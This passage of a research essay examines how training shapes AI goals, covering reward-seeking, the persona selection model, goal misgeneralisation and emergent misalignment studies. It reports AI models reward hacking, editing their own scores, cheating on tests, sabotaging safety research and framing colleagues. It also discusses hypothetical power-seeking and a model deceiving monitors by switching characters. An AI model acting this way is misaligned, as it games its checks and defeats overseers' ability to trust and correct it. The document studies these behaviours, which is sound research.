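This suggests that more varied training could make reward-seeking more likely, which is the opposite of what developers expect. But the example assumes the case most favourable to this conclusion. Many ordinary skills, such as arithmetic, also carry over, and so does trying to do what the user asked. Someone would have to measure how well each carries over in real training before using the calculation to predict anything.

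The behavioural selection model also leaves out the effect of an AI thinking about its own motives. According to one clarification of the model, this reflection may be the main influence on those motives. Many human motives come from culture rather than directly from selection on our ancestors' behaviour, and AIs with lasting memory that communicate with each other could change in a similar way after training.

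### Reward as the target of the people who train models

Another reply to Turner is that reward is still a target for the researchers, who want their reinforcement learning methods to produce policies that score highly. If the agents fail to explore, or settle for something that only tends to accompany reward, researchers will often treat this as a fault and change the method. Training that works well may therefore come closer to producing reward maximisers than the update rule alone would suggest.

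This weakens Turner's argument about exploration, because engineers are working to improve it. We can infer less from it about motives, since a researcher who looks only at scores will be equally pleased with a reward-seeker and a kludge that scores as well. Researchers also want inexpensive methods that work on many tasks, and companies want models that customers will use, so high reward in training is only part of what they select for.

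### What the views predict when reward and task separate

Suppose a coding agent has learned to write correct programs and then discovers a way to edit its own score, which training never rewarded it for doing. The predictions below are for idealised cases, and a real model could have a mixture of motives.

| What the agent pursues | It can edit its score without doing the task | It is sure that nobody will score or retrain it |
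|---|---|---|
| Things that accompanied reward, as Turner expects | Does the task | Carries on much as before |
| Passing tests, by its own search | Makes the tests pass, and ignores the score | Still makes the tests pass, even by cheating |
| Reward | Edits the score | Unclear: it may act as if something is scoring it, or follow other motives |
| Influence in deployment | Edits the score only if this won't get it replaced | May try to make its influence permanent |
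| Long-term power | Edits the score only if this helps it reach deployment | Seeks power |
| What its developers intend | Does the task | Does the task |

Familiar reward hacks are less useful for telling these views apart. If an agent writes the expected test answers directly into its program, it may be repeating a trick that worked in training, seeking reward, or trying to survive until deployment. Changing the agent's beliefs about the grader, as Højmark and colleagues did, can distinguish the first explanation from the other two.

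Redwood Research describes an "honest test" to separate the other two. Developers truthfully offer the AI full control over its weights and training in an isolated container, and watch whether it sets its reward to the maximum. An AI that cares only about its current reward should accept, even if it expects the developers to replace it afterwards. One that wants to reach deployment should decline. The test works only if the AI believes the offer, and it has good reason not to if developers have already used training to penalise it for misbehaving in such tests.

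## The view that a language model's goals belong to the character it enacts

The honest test assumes that an AI has one set of motives for developers to uncover. Language models complicate this assumption because, before any reinforcement learning, they learn to continue text written by millions of people with different goals. When a model writes a sentence that expresses a goal, that goal may belong to a character in the text, and the program computing the sentence may have no goal.

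### Continuing a speech without sharing its aims

Suppose a base model receives the first half of a speech by a senator who wants to close a steelworks. An accurate continuation will argue for closure and answer the union's objections. If the model receives the first half of the union leader's speech instead, the same weights will produce a case against closure. A model with a bias towards closure that weakened the union leader's arguments would predict real speeches less well, so training would tend to remove the bias.

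The prediction still depends on what the speaker wants. If the context leaves this unclear, the best prediction averages over the possible goals g:

P(next words | context) = Σ P(g | context) × P(next words | context, g).

In this formula, the goal is one more unknown fact about the document, like its date. The better a network predicts, the closer its probabilities come to the result of the sum, even if it doesn't compute the sum explicitly.

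So a system can predict goal-directed text without wanting anything. A predictor could still have a hidden goal and predict accurately for as long as doing so served that goal, like the robot that goes to corner A during training. But the prediction loss alone gives no reason to expect such a goal.

### Simulators and role play

The idea became well known through Janus's *Simulators*, a post from September 2022. Astral Codex Ten's *janus simulators* explains that earlier writers on AI safety had argued over three designs: an agent that pursues a goal unaided, a genie that carries out an order and waits for the next, and an oracle that only answers questions. *Simulators* argues that GPT models are none of these. They don't seem to be agents overall, but a suitable prompt can make them behave in a goal-directed way. Janus calls the model a simulator, and the people and things it writes about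 simulacra. Janus compares the simulator to the laws of physics, which govern both a person with plans and a rolling stone but don't have the person's plans.

Predicting text can be harder than writing it, as the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky pointed out. If a web page lists the product of two large primes, followed by the primes, its author only had to multiply, but a model that predicts the primes has to factor the product. A very good simulator of human writers would therefore need abilities that none of them had. Those abilities don't give the model a goal, but they mean that the computation behind a human-like character may not be human-like.

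*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) applied the idea to chatbots, mainly discussing base models. A developer can turn a base model into a chatbot by placing a description of a helpful assistant and some sample dialogue in a hidden preamble before the user's message. The model then continues the dialogue as that character plausibly would.

Shanahan and colleagues use the game of 20 questions to illustrate how loosely a model holds a role. A player asks a chatbot to think of an object, then tries to guess it by asking yes-or-no questions. Suppose the answers so far fit a mouse, a frog and a wren. When the player gives up, the chatbot names the mouse, but if the player has it generate that reply again, it may name the frog. A person who had chosen an object at the start would give the same answer each time, whereas the chatbot only keeps its answers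 consistent with what it has already written. Shanahan and colleagues think its role is likewise a range of possible characters that narrows as the conversation goes on. They note that this would change if the model wrote down an object in a hidden monologue, and current reasoning models do write at length before they answer.

In their view the simulator has no beliefs, preferences or goals. A user who coaxes threats out of a chatbot has found a nasty character and hasn't exposed the model's real self, because "it is role-play all the way down". They think the behaviour can still do harm. Science fiction contains many AIs that attack people to protect themselves, and a model playing one of them sends real emails if it is connected to an email account.

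### The two claims of the persona selection model

Companies now train their assistants far beyond the base model. In *The Persona Selection Model*, a post by Anthropic researchers, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue that the view mostly still holds despite this training. They claim that a language model learns during pretraining to simulate many "personas", which are characters based on real people, fictional people and AI systems. Post-training, they argue, then refines the model's picture of one persona, the Assistant, and people who use an AI assistant are mainly dealing with that character.

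The model and the Assistant are therefore different things. The model is a network that computes probabilities for tokens, and it can also generate the user's side of a conversation. The Assistant is the character who speaks in the assistant's turns. Marks and colleagues are wary of attributing beliefs or goals to the model but freely attribute them to the Assistant. Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a short summary of the post, compares this to discussing the psychology of Hamlet, even though he isn't real.

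They also describe post-training as changing the probabilities that the base model gives to many hypotheses about what the Assistant is like. Each training example counts as evidence for the hypotheses that predicted it. Suppose the base model gives equal probability to a patient Assistant and an irritable one. A training example shows a polite reply to a rude user, which the patient character would write with probability 0.8 and the irritable one with probability 0.2. By Bayes' rule, the probability of the patient character rises to 0.8 after one example like this and to 0.985 after three.

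Gradient descent doesn't carry out this calculation, and Marks and colleagues think a literal version of it is too strong for the evidence. But it explains why they expect an example to teach more than the behaviour it shows, since each example also changes how likely the Assistant is to be one sort of character or another. Some uncertainty about the character remains after training, so the conversation can still shift it. A prompt containing hundreds of examples in which the Assistant agrees to harmful requests can outweigh what post-training taught.

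Under the persona selection model, a language model can still learn new skills. No character in the pretraining text knew Anthropic's format for calling software tools, so the language model has to learn that the Assistant knows it. The language model can also stop enacting the Assistant. When a user's whole message was the word "prompt" in curly brackets, Claude Opus 4.5 replied with many lines of Python, apparently because it took the conversation for part of a script.

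### Who wants the job

Marks and colleagues illustrate personas with a short story that the base model of Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed. Linda hopes that her former colleague David will recommend her for a job as a vice-president. She doesn't know that David is pursuing the same job, which he has waited for his whole career. He gives her a lukewarm reference, and her chances fade.

To continue the story well, the model has to keep track of David's ambition. Suppose the opening leaves his motives unclear, and the model gives a probability of 0.2 to his being a rival for the job. If a rival would write a lukewarm reference nine times in ten and a friend one time in ten, the model should give a lukewarm reference a probability of 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26. Once the story reveals that David wants the job, that probability rises to 0.9. David's goal is represented inside the model and affects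 what it writes.

The ambition to get the job belongs to David, as the desire for revenge belongs to Hamlet, and not to the model. If someone changed the opening so that David was loyal, the model would presumably write a glowing reference. If the story followed Linda instead, it would write her plans for getting round him. The model's continuation suits the opening in every version, but it doesn't always work towards getting David the job. The model also has to predict the choices of the story's implied author, who may want to show how ambition spoils friendships.

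Now suppose the character is an assistant with access to a real company's email and a reason to hold Linda back. The lukewarm reference arrives in a real inbox. Post-training has also made this character the default, so it appears in nearly every conversation. If the character reliably works towards some outcome, that outcome meets the definition of a model's goal used so far, and it makes little practical difference whether we attribute the goal to the character or the deployed model. The distinction does matter for predicting when the goal will disappear, because if it belongs to a character, a prompt that changes the character should also change the goal.

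*Where is the Mind?* (2026), a philosophical paper, also distinguishes a passing role from a persona. It reserves "persona" for a stable profile that observers could recognise elsewhere, which a man in a four-sentence story may not have. It treats the Assistant as the privileged case. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) applies the same idea in an experiment. The researchers gave Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, 15 different persona descriptions and ran each on the same 500 tasks. They then fitted a separate set of preferences for each persona and for the model with no description, rather than a single set for the model as a whole.

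### Evidence from inside the network

If the Assistant is one character among many, the network should represent it with the same internal features it uses for other characters. This prediction could have failed, since post-training might have created new features for the Assistant.

Many of the relevant studies use sparse autoencoders, networks that break a model's internal activity into separate features, each active on only a few inputs. Marks and colleagues report that an autoencoder trained on a base model usually still works on the post-trained version, so most features seem to keep their meaning. One feature in Claude 3 Sonnet is active when the Assistant faces an ethical dilemma and in stories about people who face one. A feature in Claude 3.5 Haiku is active in descriptions of people panicking and when someone threatens to shut the Assistant down.

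Such overlaps could be coincidences that have no effect on behaviour, so researchers have also tried changing the features. When they artificially increased the activity of features that respond to sycophancy, secrecy or sarcasm in ordinary human text, the Assistant showed the corresponding trait. Lu and colleagues found a direction in the network's activity that separates the Assistant from other characters, with helpful professionals close to the Assistant's end. Pushing the activity away from that end made models respond as if they were no longer AI assistants. The same direction already exists in the base models, where it appears to represent human characters who resemble an assistant.

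This is good evidence that post-training builds the Assistant out of material from pretraining, but weaker evidence that nothing else is there. Marks and colleagues warn that features from pretraining may be easier for researchers to interpret than new ones, in which case current methods would mostly find the old ones. Some features do exist only after post-training. In one study they made up less than 1% of the total, and they often concern behaviour specific to assistants, such as refusing a request. Their small number doesn't make them unimportant, because a single new feature could affect many decisions.

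### Tests published since February 2026

One commenter on the post objected that the theory could have been made to fit most of the evidence even if the results had gone the other way, and asked for predictions made in advance. Later studies partly meet this request, although some were not designed to test the theory.

*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) gives the most direct evidence that the assistant's character traits originate in pretraining. It took snapshots of a model during pretraining and extracted from each a direction in the network's activity that corresponds to a character trait. Adding directions from early snapshots to the finished assistant's activity still changed its behaviour. The paper concludes that once a trait has formed, post-training "only tunes its volume". *Whether, Not Which* (2026) reports something similar for emotions. Simple classifiers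 could read emotional content from the internal activity of base models as accurately as from that of post-trained ones. The paper presents this as direct support for the persona selection model, but the support is modest because information can be present in a network without affecting what the Assistant does.

Further training can strengthen some effects of a persona and weaken others. *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (2026) measured how much a model's answers change when the prompt gives it a persona with some attribute, such as a gender, and compared base models with their later versions. On average, training multiplied these effects by between 0.76 and 4.96, depending on the model. In the open model OLMo-3, training on example answers strengthened the effect in 157 of 171 combinations of attribute and task, but weakened the effects of gender in all three tasks.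 The effects mostly kept their direction, which agrees with the view that training adjusts what is already in the base model. But the adjustment is uneven, so a developer can't assume that the Assistant is a character from the base model with every trait strengthened equally.

*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes an attempt to instil a character by training a model, from the start of pretraining, on material about a persona with chosen values. At the end of pretraining, the model scored 52.1% on a test of those values, against 49.3% for an ordinary model, a difference that chance could easily produce. Most of the advantage appeared only after further training designed to bring the persona out. The persona selection model predicts roughly this, since it holds that post-training selects one of the characters learned in pretraining. Testing a base model may therefore reveal little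 about the assistant that developers will make from it.

*Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) reports a result that fits this view less well. Models and people chose their own goals while learning a task. The models chose differently from people, and instructing them to act like human participants barely reduced the difference. Marks and colleagues usually explain unhuman behaviour by saying that the network is trying to portray a human-like character but lacks the ability. That works well for a model that miscounts the letters in a word, just as a novelist who is bad at arithmetic will write characters who are bad at it too. It works less well here, because the theory predicts that a model's intentions will be human-like even where its execution isn't, and choosing a goal is closer to an intention. The theory's defenders could still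 say that people in learning experiments are rare in the training text, so the model has a poor picture of what they do.

### Whether anything outside the character has goals

Marks and colleagues leave open how much of an AI assistant's behaviour the Assistant character explains. If the character explains all of it, making the assistant safe only requires giving the character safe intentions.

On one view, the model is a shoggoth, a monster from H. P. Lovecraft's stories, that wears the Assistant as a mask. It has alien goals and plays the character only while that serves them, so it might stop in an unfamiliar situation. On the other view, the model is like an operating system running a simulation with the Assistant inside it. Any goals belong to the Assistant, and the system computes what happens next without any preference about the outcome. Post-training may add simple mechanisms to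 the system, such as a filter that blocks sexual content, but it doesn't add a new agent.

On an intermediate view, a model could have a goal that none of its characters has, even without a monster behind them. If developers reward a model for keeping users engaged, it might learn several personalities and switch between them when it estimates that the user is too bored. None of the characters would aim at engagement, but the model's behaviour as a whole would be organised to produce it. Deception could arise in the same way. Suppose a model can play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020, and developers train it to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to switch to Bob whenever the subject comes up. Because Bob answers instead of Alice, the denial is honest, and the user is misled without any character lying. A monitor that looks for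 signs of a lying character might find nothing.

Marks and colleagues looked for preferences outside the character by having Claude Sonnet 4.5 continue a user's message. In the message, the user offers a harmless probability problem if a coin lands heads, and a program for poisoning a city's water supply if it lands tails. The text stops just before the result, and the model continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Across 50 versions with different tasks and with the sides swapped, it favoured the outcome that led to the task it preferred, while its base model typically gave each side about 50%.

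The Assistant isn't speaking at that point, and it doesn't control the coin. So a strict version of the operating-system picture, in which post-training changes only how the Assistant talks, is wrong. But the result is only weak evidence for the shoggoth view. The model itself might have acquired the Assistant's preferences, the Assistant's traits might have spread to everything the model writes, or the model might have learned to predict stories in which events go the Assistant's way.

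Another observation is some evidence for the operating system view. When Claude Opus 4.6 received a request for a poem about cats without the usual chat formatting, it continued the text as if it were part of a data file, much as a base model would. Marks and colleagues take the general lack of goals in such text as evidence against a strong shoggoth. This evidence is limited because an agent hiding its goals would have no reason to reveal them in a data file.

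### What heavy reinforcement learning could change

The main objection to the persona view is that reinforcement learning may create goals that no character in the text had. *How does Reinforcement Learning Affect Models*, a forum post, introduces the view with a model that learns to predict three people, Larry, Bob and Alice. It notes that developers are now scaling up reinforcement learning to make models more powerful. If developers reward such a model for solving problems that none of the three could solve, the resulting model need not resemble any of them.

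Networks that start from random weights have reached superhuman strength at chess and Go through reinforcement learning alone, without any human games to imitate. Their skill at pursuing a win can't come from a character, because they were never trained on text about one. Marks and colleagues accept this example.

The target distribution for reinforcement learning derived earlier, π₀(y)e^(r(y)/β)/Z, shows how far the training could go. It has the form of Bayes' rule, with the base model's probabilities as the prior and the reward as evidence. Suppose a strange way of working has a probability of 0.0001 before reinforcement learning and earns a reward of 1, while everything else earns 0. Its target probability is only 0.0007 if β is 0.5, but 0.69 if β is 0.1. The second case is still formally a selection from what the model could already write, but because a language model gives every string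 of tokens some probability, "selection" rules out very little when the penalty is weak enough.

Marks and colleagues reply that a pretrained model, unlike a chess network, already contains flexible machinery for portraying people who pursue goals, and that training can probably adapt this machinery more easily than it can build a second kind of agency beside it. They compare this to the way evolution reshaped the same forelimb bones into arms, wings and flippers. Most post-training also rewards things that a knowledgeable, helpful person might do. It is unclear how much post-training teaches from scratch. In one study they cite, models struggled to learn unfamiliar encryption schemes, but in another, small models appeared to gain a new ability to solve hard chess puzzles.

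They add that post-training grew substantially in 2025 and that, in their experience, the theory didn't become a worse guide. All three work closely with these models, but this is their impression rather than a measurement. They expect larger-scale training to create more opportunities for goals to form outside any persona, especially if developers train models on work unlike anything a person does, such as running hundreds of factories at once.

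Højmark and colleagues found that o3 snapshots from later in training followed the grader more often, a result that two different explanations predict. A critic of this view could say that training had created a new goal. A defender could answer that books and forums are full of students who study only what will be in the exam, and that training selected a character like them.

The AI 2027 scenario, a detailed forecast of AI development, describes a case that fits neither reading neatly. Its fictional company first trains a model to have a helpful, harmless and honest identity. Further training on long tasks then gradually distorts that identity. Its standard of honesty comes to permit convenient phrasing, and aims that began as means to being helpful, such as gathering resources, become ends in themselves. The model has no alien agent hidden behind the Assistant, and it never switches to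 another character from its training text. The Assistant character remains but has changed so much that developers could no longer infer its goals from the characters in the pretraining text.

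## Whether the training objective predicts behaviour in new situations

If training makes the written objective the model's goal, the reward function should be enough to predict what the model will do on a task unlike those in its training. On Turner's account, the prediction also requires knowing what else accompanied the reward. On the persona selection model, it requires knowing what the rewarded behaviour suggests about the Assistant's character. Researchers have tested these ideas by holding one part of training fixed while changing another.

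### The agent that ran past the coin

CoinRun is a simple video game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and must dodge enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents with a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and 0 for anything else. The levels varied in layout, but the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When the team moved the coin, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level, avoiding enemies as competently as before.

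Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that the agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them for an outcome other than the one that earned reward. The reward function was correct, but in the training levels an agent that seeks the coin and an agent that runs to the right get the same reward.

An agent that ignores the coin will still bump into it sometimes, so the team estimated how often an agent would miss the coin if it were invisible. Their agent missed it less often than that, so it may not have been completely indifferent to the coin. In a replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels and a baseline agent in 55.50%. This small gap might only reflect the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

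The agent's goal could have been to run right or to reach the wall. To find out which, Langosco and colleagues let the agent pass through the wall. It went through and kept going right all 114 times it got there. The critic, the part of the system that estimates future reward during training, gave its highest estimates just before the wall. So the critic and the part that chooses actions had learned different substitutes for the coin from the same rewards.

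When the team placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, agents went for it much more often in the test levels. Suppose an agent ignores the coin but touches it by accident in half of those levels. Its average reward is then 9.9 instead of 10, so a 1% difference in reward can change what an agent pursues. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), another replication, found that varying the coin's position within the last 20% of each level was enough to train agents that found coins anywhere. But in a maze where the reward was a piece of cheese near the top right corner, Langosco and colleagues' agents kept relying on the cheese's location until it could appear in quite a large area.

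These results count against the view that a correct reward function is enough, and they fit Turner's claim that training equally favours everything that always accompanies reward. A forecaster could have listed the coin, the wall and the right-hand side as candidates by looking at the levels, but choosing between them is harder. When the team trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line and then offered it a yellow gem and a red line, the agent chose the gem 89% of the time. Nobody could have predicted from the reward function or the training mazes that colour would matter more than shape.

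### Insecure code and unrelated answers

Unlike a CoinRun agent, which has learned only from its game, a language model has already learned a great deal about people when its later training begins. That knowledge can affect what it learns from a narrow set of examples.

In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained language models to imitate answers to programming requests. The answers contained security holes that the user hadn't asked for and wasn't warned about. The models then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code, as Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) recount in *Conditional misalignment*. The original team called this emergent misalignment. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), it was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

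The experiment had two controls. In one, the requests were the same but the answers contained secure code. Those models did not become broadly misaligned, which rules out training on code in general as the cause. In the other, the answers contained the same insecure code, but the user gave a legitimate reason for wanting it, such as teaching a security class. Those models did not become broadly misaligned either.

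The second control matters most here because both sets of models learned by imitation from the same answers, and only the requests differed. Someone who knew the loss formula and had read every answer, but not the requests, could not have predicted which models would praise Nazis. Betley and colleagues suggested that a legitimate request explains the insecure code without any malice on the assistant's part. The persona selection model would predict this.

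Dubiński and colleagues found that the control, training on requested insecure code, can also lead to misaligned answers. They trained seven copies of GPT-4.1 on this code. The copies gave almost no misaligned answers to the usual test questions, but when the questions came with a note about preparing materials for a class, 7.1% of answers were misaligned. Copies trained on secure code gave almost no misaligned answers with or without the note. The effect was barely present in GPT-4o, at 0.3%.

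Mixing in harmless examples can hide the problem in the same way. After training on 90% insecure code and 10% ordinary helpful conversation, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers at most 2.1% of the time in the standard test. The rate was 43.3% when the model was told to give its answer as a piece of Python text. In another experiment, GPT-4o was trained on recipes, a fifth of them for poisonous fish dishes and the rest harmless and without fish. It gave misaligned replies to 8.7% of messages from a user bored on a fishing trip, but to none from a user bored on a road trip.

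A forecast therefore has to account for how closely a new situation resembles the harmful examples. These results also complicate the idea that training selects one character for the Assistant, because the same weights produced very different characters depending on small cues in the prompt.

### Reward hacking with and without permission

In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported a similar effect from reinforcement learning. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) describes how that study worked. Models learned about ways to cheat on coding tasks, either from invented documents or from their prompts. The researchers then trained the models on tasks from Anthropic's real training process where those cheats earned reward. Models that learned to cheat also misbehaved in unrelated tests, including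 by sabotaging safety research and cooperating with malicious users.

MacDiarmid and colleagues largely prevented this without changing the reward. They used inoculation prompting, which adds an instruction to the training prompts that asks for or permits the unwanted behaviour. Developers then omit the instruction when they use the model. In a simple example from *Inoculation Prompting*, every training answer is in Spanish and in capital letters. If the training prompts include "You always speak in Spanish", the model learns to use capitals but still answers in English when the instruction is removed.

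In Anthropic's study, the added instruction presented cheating as acceptable. The models still learned to cheat, but their misbehaviour didn't spread to other tasks. The policy-gradient update helps explain how this is possible. A different prompt leaves the reward for cheating unchanged but changes the gradient of ln π that the reward multiplies. If the prompt permits cheating, even an obedient assistant might cheat, so the update can make cheating more likely without making the assistant less obedient in general.

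Golechha and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, tried to reproduce the study with four open models. As a control, they ran the same training with the cheats disabled. With the cheats available, the models learned to cheat in most runs, even though the prompt told them not to, but broader misalignment was inconsistent. The highest average misalignment rate over six tests in this setting was 6.4%, for the 32-billion-parameter Olmo model. It did worst on a test where it could gain influence by framing a colleague for breaking the law, and it framed the colleague 27% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B hardly changed.

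Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, found a clearer effect in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They gave it 103 programming problems with incorrect tests, so that a correct program would fail. The model could pass by quitting before the tests ran or by writing the expected outputs directly into its program. They trained five copies in each condition:

| Training | Learned to cheat? | Broader misalignment |
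|---|---|---|
| Cheats available, no permission | Yes | Clear increase |
| Cheats available, prompt permits them | Yes | Similar to models that never learned to cheat |
| Cheats disabled | No | No such increase |

The first two conditions had the same reward function and both produced models that cheated, but only the first produced broad misalignment. The comparison isn't perfect, because permission also affects which answers a model tries and how quickly it learns to cheat.

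Jose and Stastny then tried to give the model this permission before reinforcement learning, by training it on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as a way to help developers find faults. The model came to describe cheating favourably, even when challenged. But after reinforcement learning without permission in the prompt, it was more misaligned than models that had never seen the documents, with individual runs scoring 0.37 to 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36. When other documents linked cheating to particular ethical opinions instead, the models that learned to cheat adopted those opinions. The team concludes that such documents can create a new association but do not easily override an old one. So a model's stated beliefs before training do not reliably predict what it will learn.

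Researchers disagree somewhat about how inoculation works. Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, report that a fixed prompt can confine a new behaviour to conversations containing that prompt, whatever it says. To control for this, *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* compared real inoculation prompts with placebo prompts, and the real ones reduced emergent misalignment further. A strong one reduced it from about 7% to below 0.5% in three models. The content of the prompt therefore seems to matter, at least for those models. Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit, but a reply under their post agrees that the low rates and wide error bars make the result hard to interpret.

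Inoculation can also leave misalignment that appears only with certain cues. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant". Afterwards, even harmless prompts such as "You are a direct, honest assistant" led to misaligned answers. The same prompts had no such effect on the original model or on copies trained on secure code. In a different experiment, copies trained on their own answers, as in reinforcement learning, were less affected than copies trained on another model's.

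The results with permission to cheat are better explained by a character than by a simple reward-seeker, since permission should not change how much an agent wants reward. Other evidence points towards reward-seeking. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, concluded in August 2026 that agents in an OpenAI test had mainly been trying to understand the test's scorer.

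### Random rewards that improved mathematics

Tests that a model can exploit still carry some information about what their designers want. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) tried rewards that carry much less. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open mathematics model, for 300 steps with several reward functions. Before training, it solved 49.4% of the problems in MATH-500, a standard test.

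| What earned a reward of 1 | Gain on MATH-500, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The most common of the original model's 64 answers | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Putting an answer in a box, right or wrong | 13.8 |

When a coin toss decides the reward, the average reward is 0.5 whatever the model writes. The written objective is therefore flat, and following it exactly would not change the model. As a check, Shao and colleagues also set the chance of a reward to zero, which made every gradient zero and left the model unchanged. Chances of 0.001, 0.3 and 0.7 gave gains similar to those from the coin toss, though at different speeds.

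The same rewards rarely helped models from other families. The OLMo2 models improved substantially only when the correct answer earned the reward, and some Llama models got worse with random rewards. Since the rewards were the same, the difference must come largely from what each model had already learned.

Shao and colleagues identified Qwen's habit of reasoning in Python code, which it couldn't run, as one likely factor in its improvement. Qwen used code in 65% of its answers before training and in over 90% afterwards. Before training, 60.9% of the answers with code were right, compared with 28.0% of the others. If every answer had used code and these accuracies had stayed the same, the total would have risen by only 11.5 points, to 60.9%. The actual gain was larger, so the answers must also have improved in some other way.

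In a revised version of the paper, Shao and colleagues explain how random rewards could strengthen a habit. The algorithm they used, GRPO, compares each answer's reward with the average for a group of answers to the same question. When rewards are random, the increases and decreases in probability should cancel out on average. But GRPO, like PPO, limits how far an update can move a probability. Suppose the limit is 20% and the model has a 0.9 probability of beginning its answer with code. That probability can rise by at most 11%, to 1, so the limit never blocks an increase, but it does block decreases below 0.72. Over many random updates, behaviour that was already common tends to become more common.

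Other researchers dispute this. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the debate, one group attributes the gains to contamination, meaning that the test problems were in the training text. Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.60% of MATH-500 problems when given the first 60% of each, compared with 3.80% for Llama3.1-8B. On a set of problems that the models couldn't have seen, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) similarly proposes that random rewards lead the model to retrieve memorised answers. Shao and colleagues' own results are consistent with this. On AIME 2025, a competition held after the models' training data ended, correct rewards had a clear advantage, and the others changed the score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points.

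Another group argues that the bias from GRPO's limit is too small to matter and reports gains in some stronger models outside the Qwen family. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) suggests that limited updates with random rewards mainly change how varied the model's answers are. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) shows that the prompt matters as well. When OLMo-2 was trained with random rewards on meaningless strings of tokens, its final accuracy in mathematics depended strongly on whether an instruction to solve a mathematics problem came before the string.

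*Checking the Checkers* treats the question as open, because the studies used different prompts, models and limits. Under all the explanations, the starting model can matter more than the reward, at least when a test measures something the model can already do. That supports the idea that later training often selects from what a base model has learned. But the experiments tested skill at mathematics, so they don't show that a random reward could give a model a new goal.

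### Forecasting preferences from a training history

The best evidence that training does predict behaviour comes from maze experiments in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026). Brown and Young trained 298 agents to find objects such as a red cross or a black ring. Some agents learned one goal, and others learned a second goal after the first. They then put each agent in mazes with two objects, often in combinations it had never seen, and recorded which object it reached first. They tested all 276 possible pairs of 24 objects, 100 times each.

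The agents' choices between unfamiliar objects were mostly consistent, even though nothing in training determined how they should choose. Brown and Young gave each object a score based on three quarters of an agent's choices, and the scores correctly predicted the more popular object in 89.73% of the remaining pairs. This shows that the agents had fairly stable preferences, but it doesn't show that anyone could predict those preferences from training.

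For that, Brown and Young simulate how training changes the value of each colour and shape. If φ lists the features of an object and w is a list of ten numbers, the object's value is φ·Sw, where the matrix S describes how strongly agents respond to each feature. Training on a goal raises its value to a fixed level, 1/τ, by changing w to

w + ((1/τ − φ·Sw) / ‖Sᵀφ‖²) Sᵀφ.

Suppose all features are equally noticeable, every value starts at 0, and training raises the goal's total value to a level of 4. Training on a red cross gives red and cross a value of 2 each. If the next goal is a black cross, its value is already 2 because of its shape, so training adds only 1 to black and 1 to cross. Red is then worth 2, black 1 and cross 3. The agent should choose a red ring over a black one 73% of the time, whereas someone who considered only the latest goal would expect it to prefer the black ring.

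The method needed 57 fitted numbers for all 298 agents, and it predicted their choices better than the alternatives that Brown and Young tried. An alternative that used only the last stage of training did worse, and one that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well. The method also worked when Brown and Young fitted it only to agents with one goal and used it to predict the choices of agents with two.

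This supports the idea that objectives predict behaviour, provided the forecaster considers every stage of training. It gives less support to the idea that behaviour can be inferred directly from a reward function, because Brown and Young had to estimate S from the behaviour of similar agents. Their agents generally responded to shape more than colour, whereas Langosco and colleagues' agent with the yellow gem responded more to colour. They also used one type of network, one kind of task and one run for each training history, so it's unclear how well the approach would work for a language model.

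### An experiment to separate the views

Each of these experiments tests only some of the explanations. A more decisive experiment would vary the reward, the prompt and the starting model separately, and researchers would record their predictions before training.

Researchers could start with two base models, one trained on ordinary text and the other on text in which cheating on tests has no association with bad character. The texts should differ from the start of pretraining, because Jose and Stastny's results suggest that documents added later may not override the association. Copies of both models would then train on coding tasks, with some copies rewarded for cheating and others only for honest solutions. Half of each group would get a prompt that permits cheating, and the rest would get one that forbids it. Copies with the same reward function should learn from the same recorded answers,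 so that the prompt doesn't also change how often they cheat.

The final test would involve something unlike coding, such as handling a company's email, where a dishonest reply would make a task easier. Before the test, researchers could use Højmark and colleagues' method to change what some copies believe about the grader. For the copies that earned reward by cheating, the views make different predictions in their simplest forms:

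| What training produced | Effect of permission to cheat in training | Effect of the different pretraining text | Effect of believing that the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|---|
| The written objective as a goal | None | None | None |
| Habits that accompanied reward | Some, if the prompt changed which habits were active | Some, if the model started with different habits | Little |
| Reward-seeking | Little | Little | Much more honest |
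| A character suggested by the examples | Less dishonest | Less dishonest | Little, unless the character cares about grades |

A real model would probably fall between these rows, so researchers could ask each side for probabilities and score them by how far they differ from the model's actual choices, as Brown and Young scored their forecasts. They would also need several training runs for each condition. Two of Golechha and colleagues' small Olmo models were trained identically except for the random seed, yet one framed its colleague 65% of the time and the other 39%.

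## Whether a deployed model's goal can be identified

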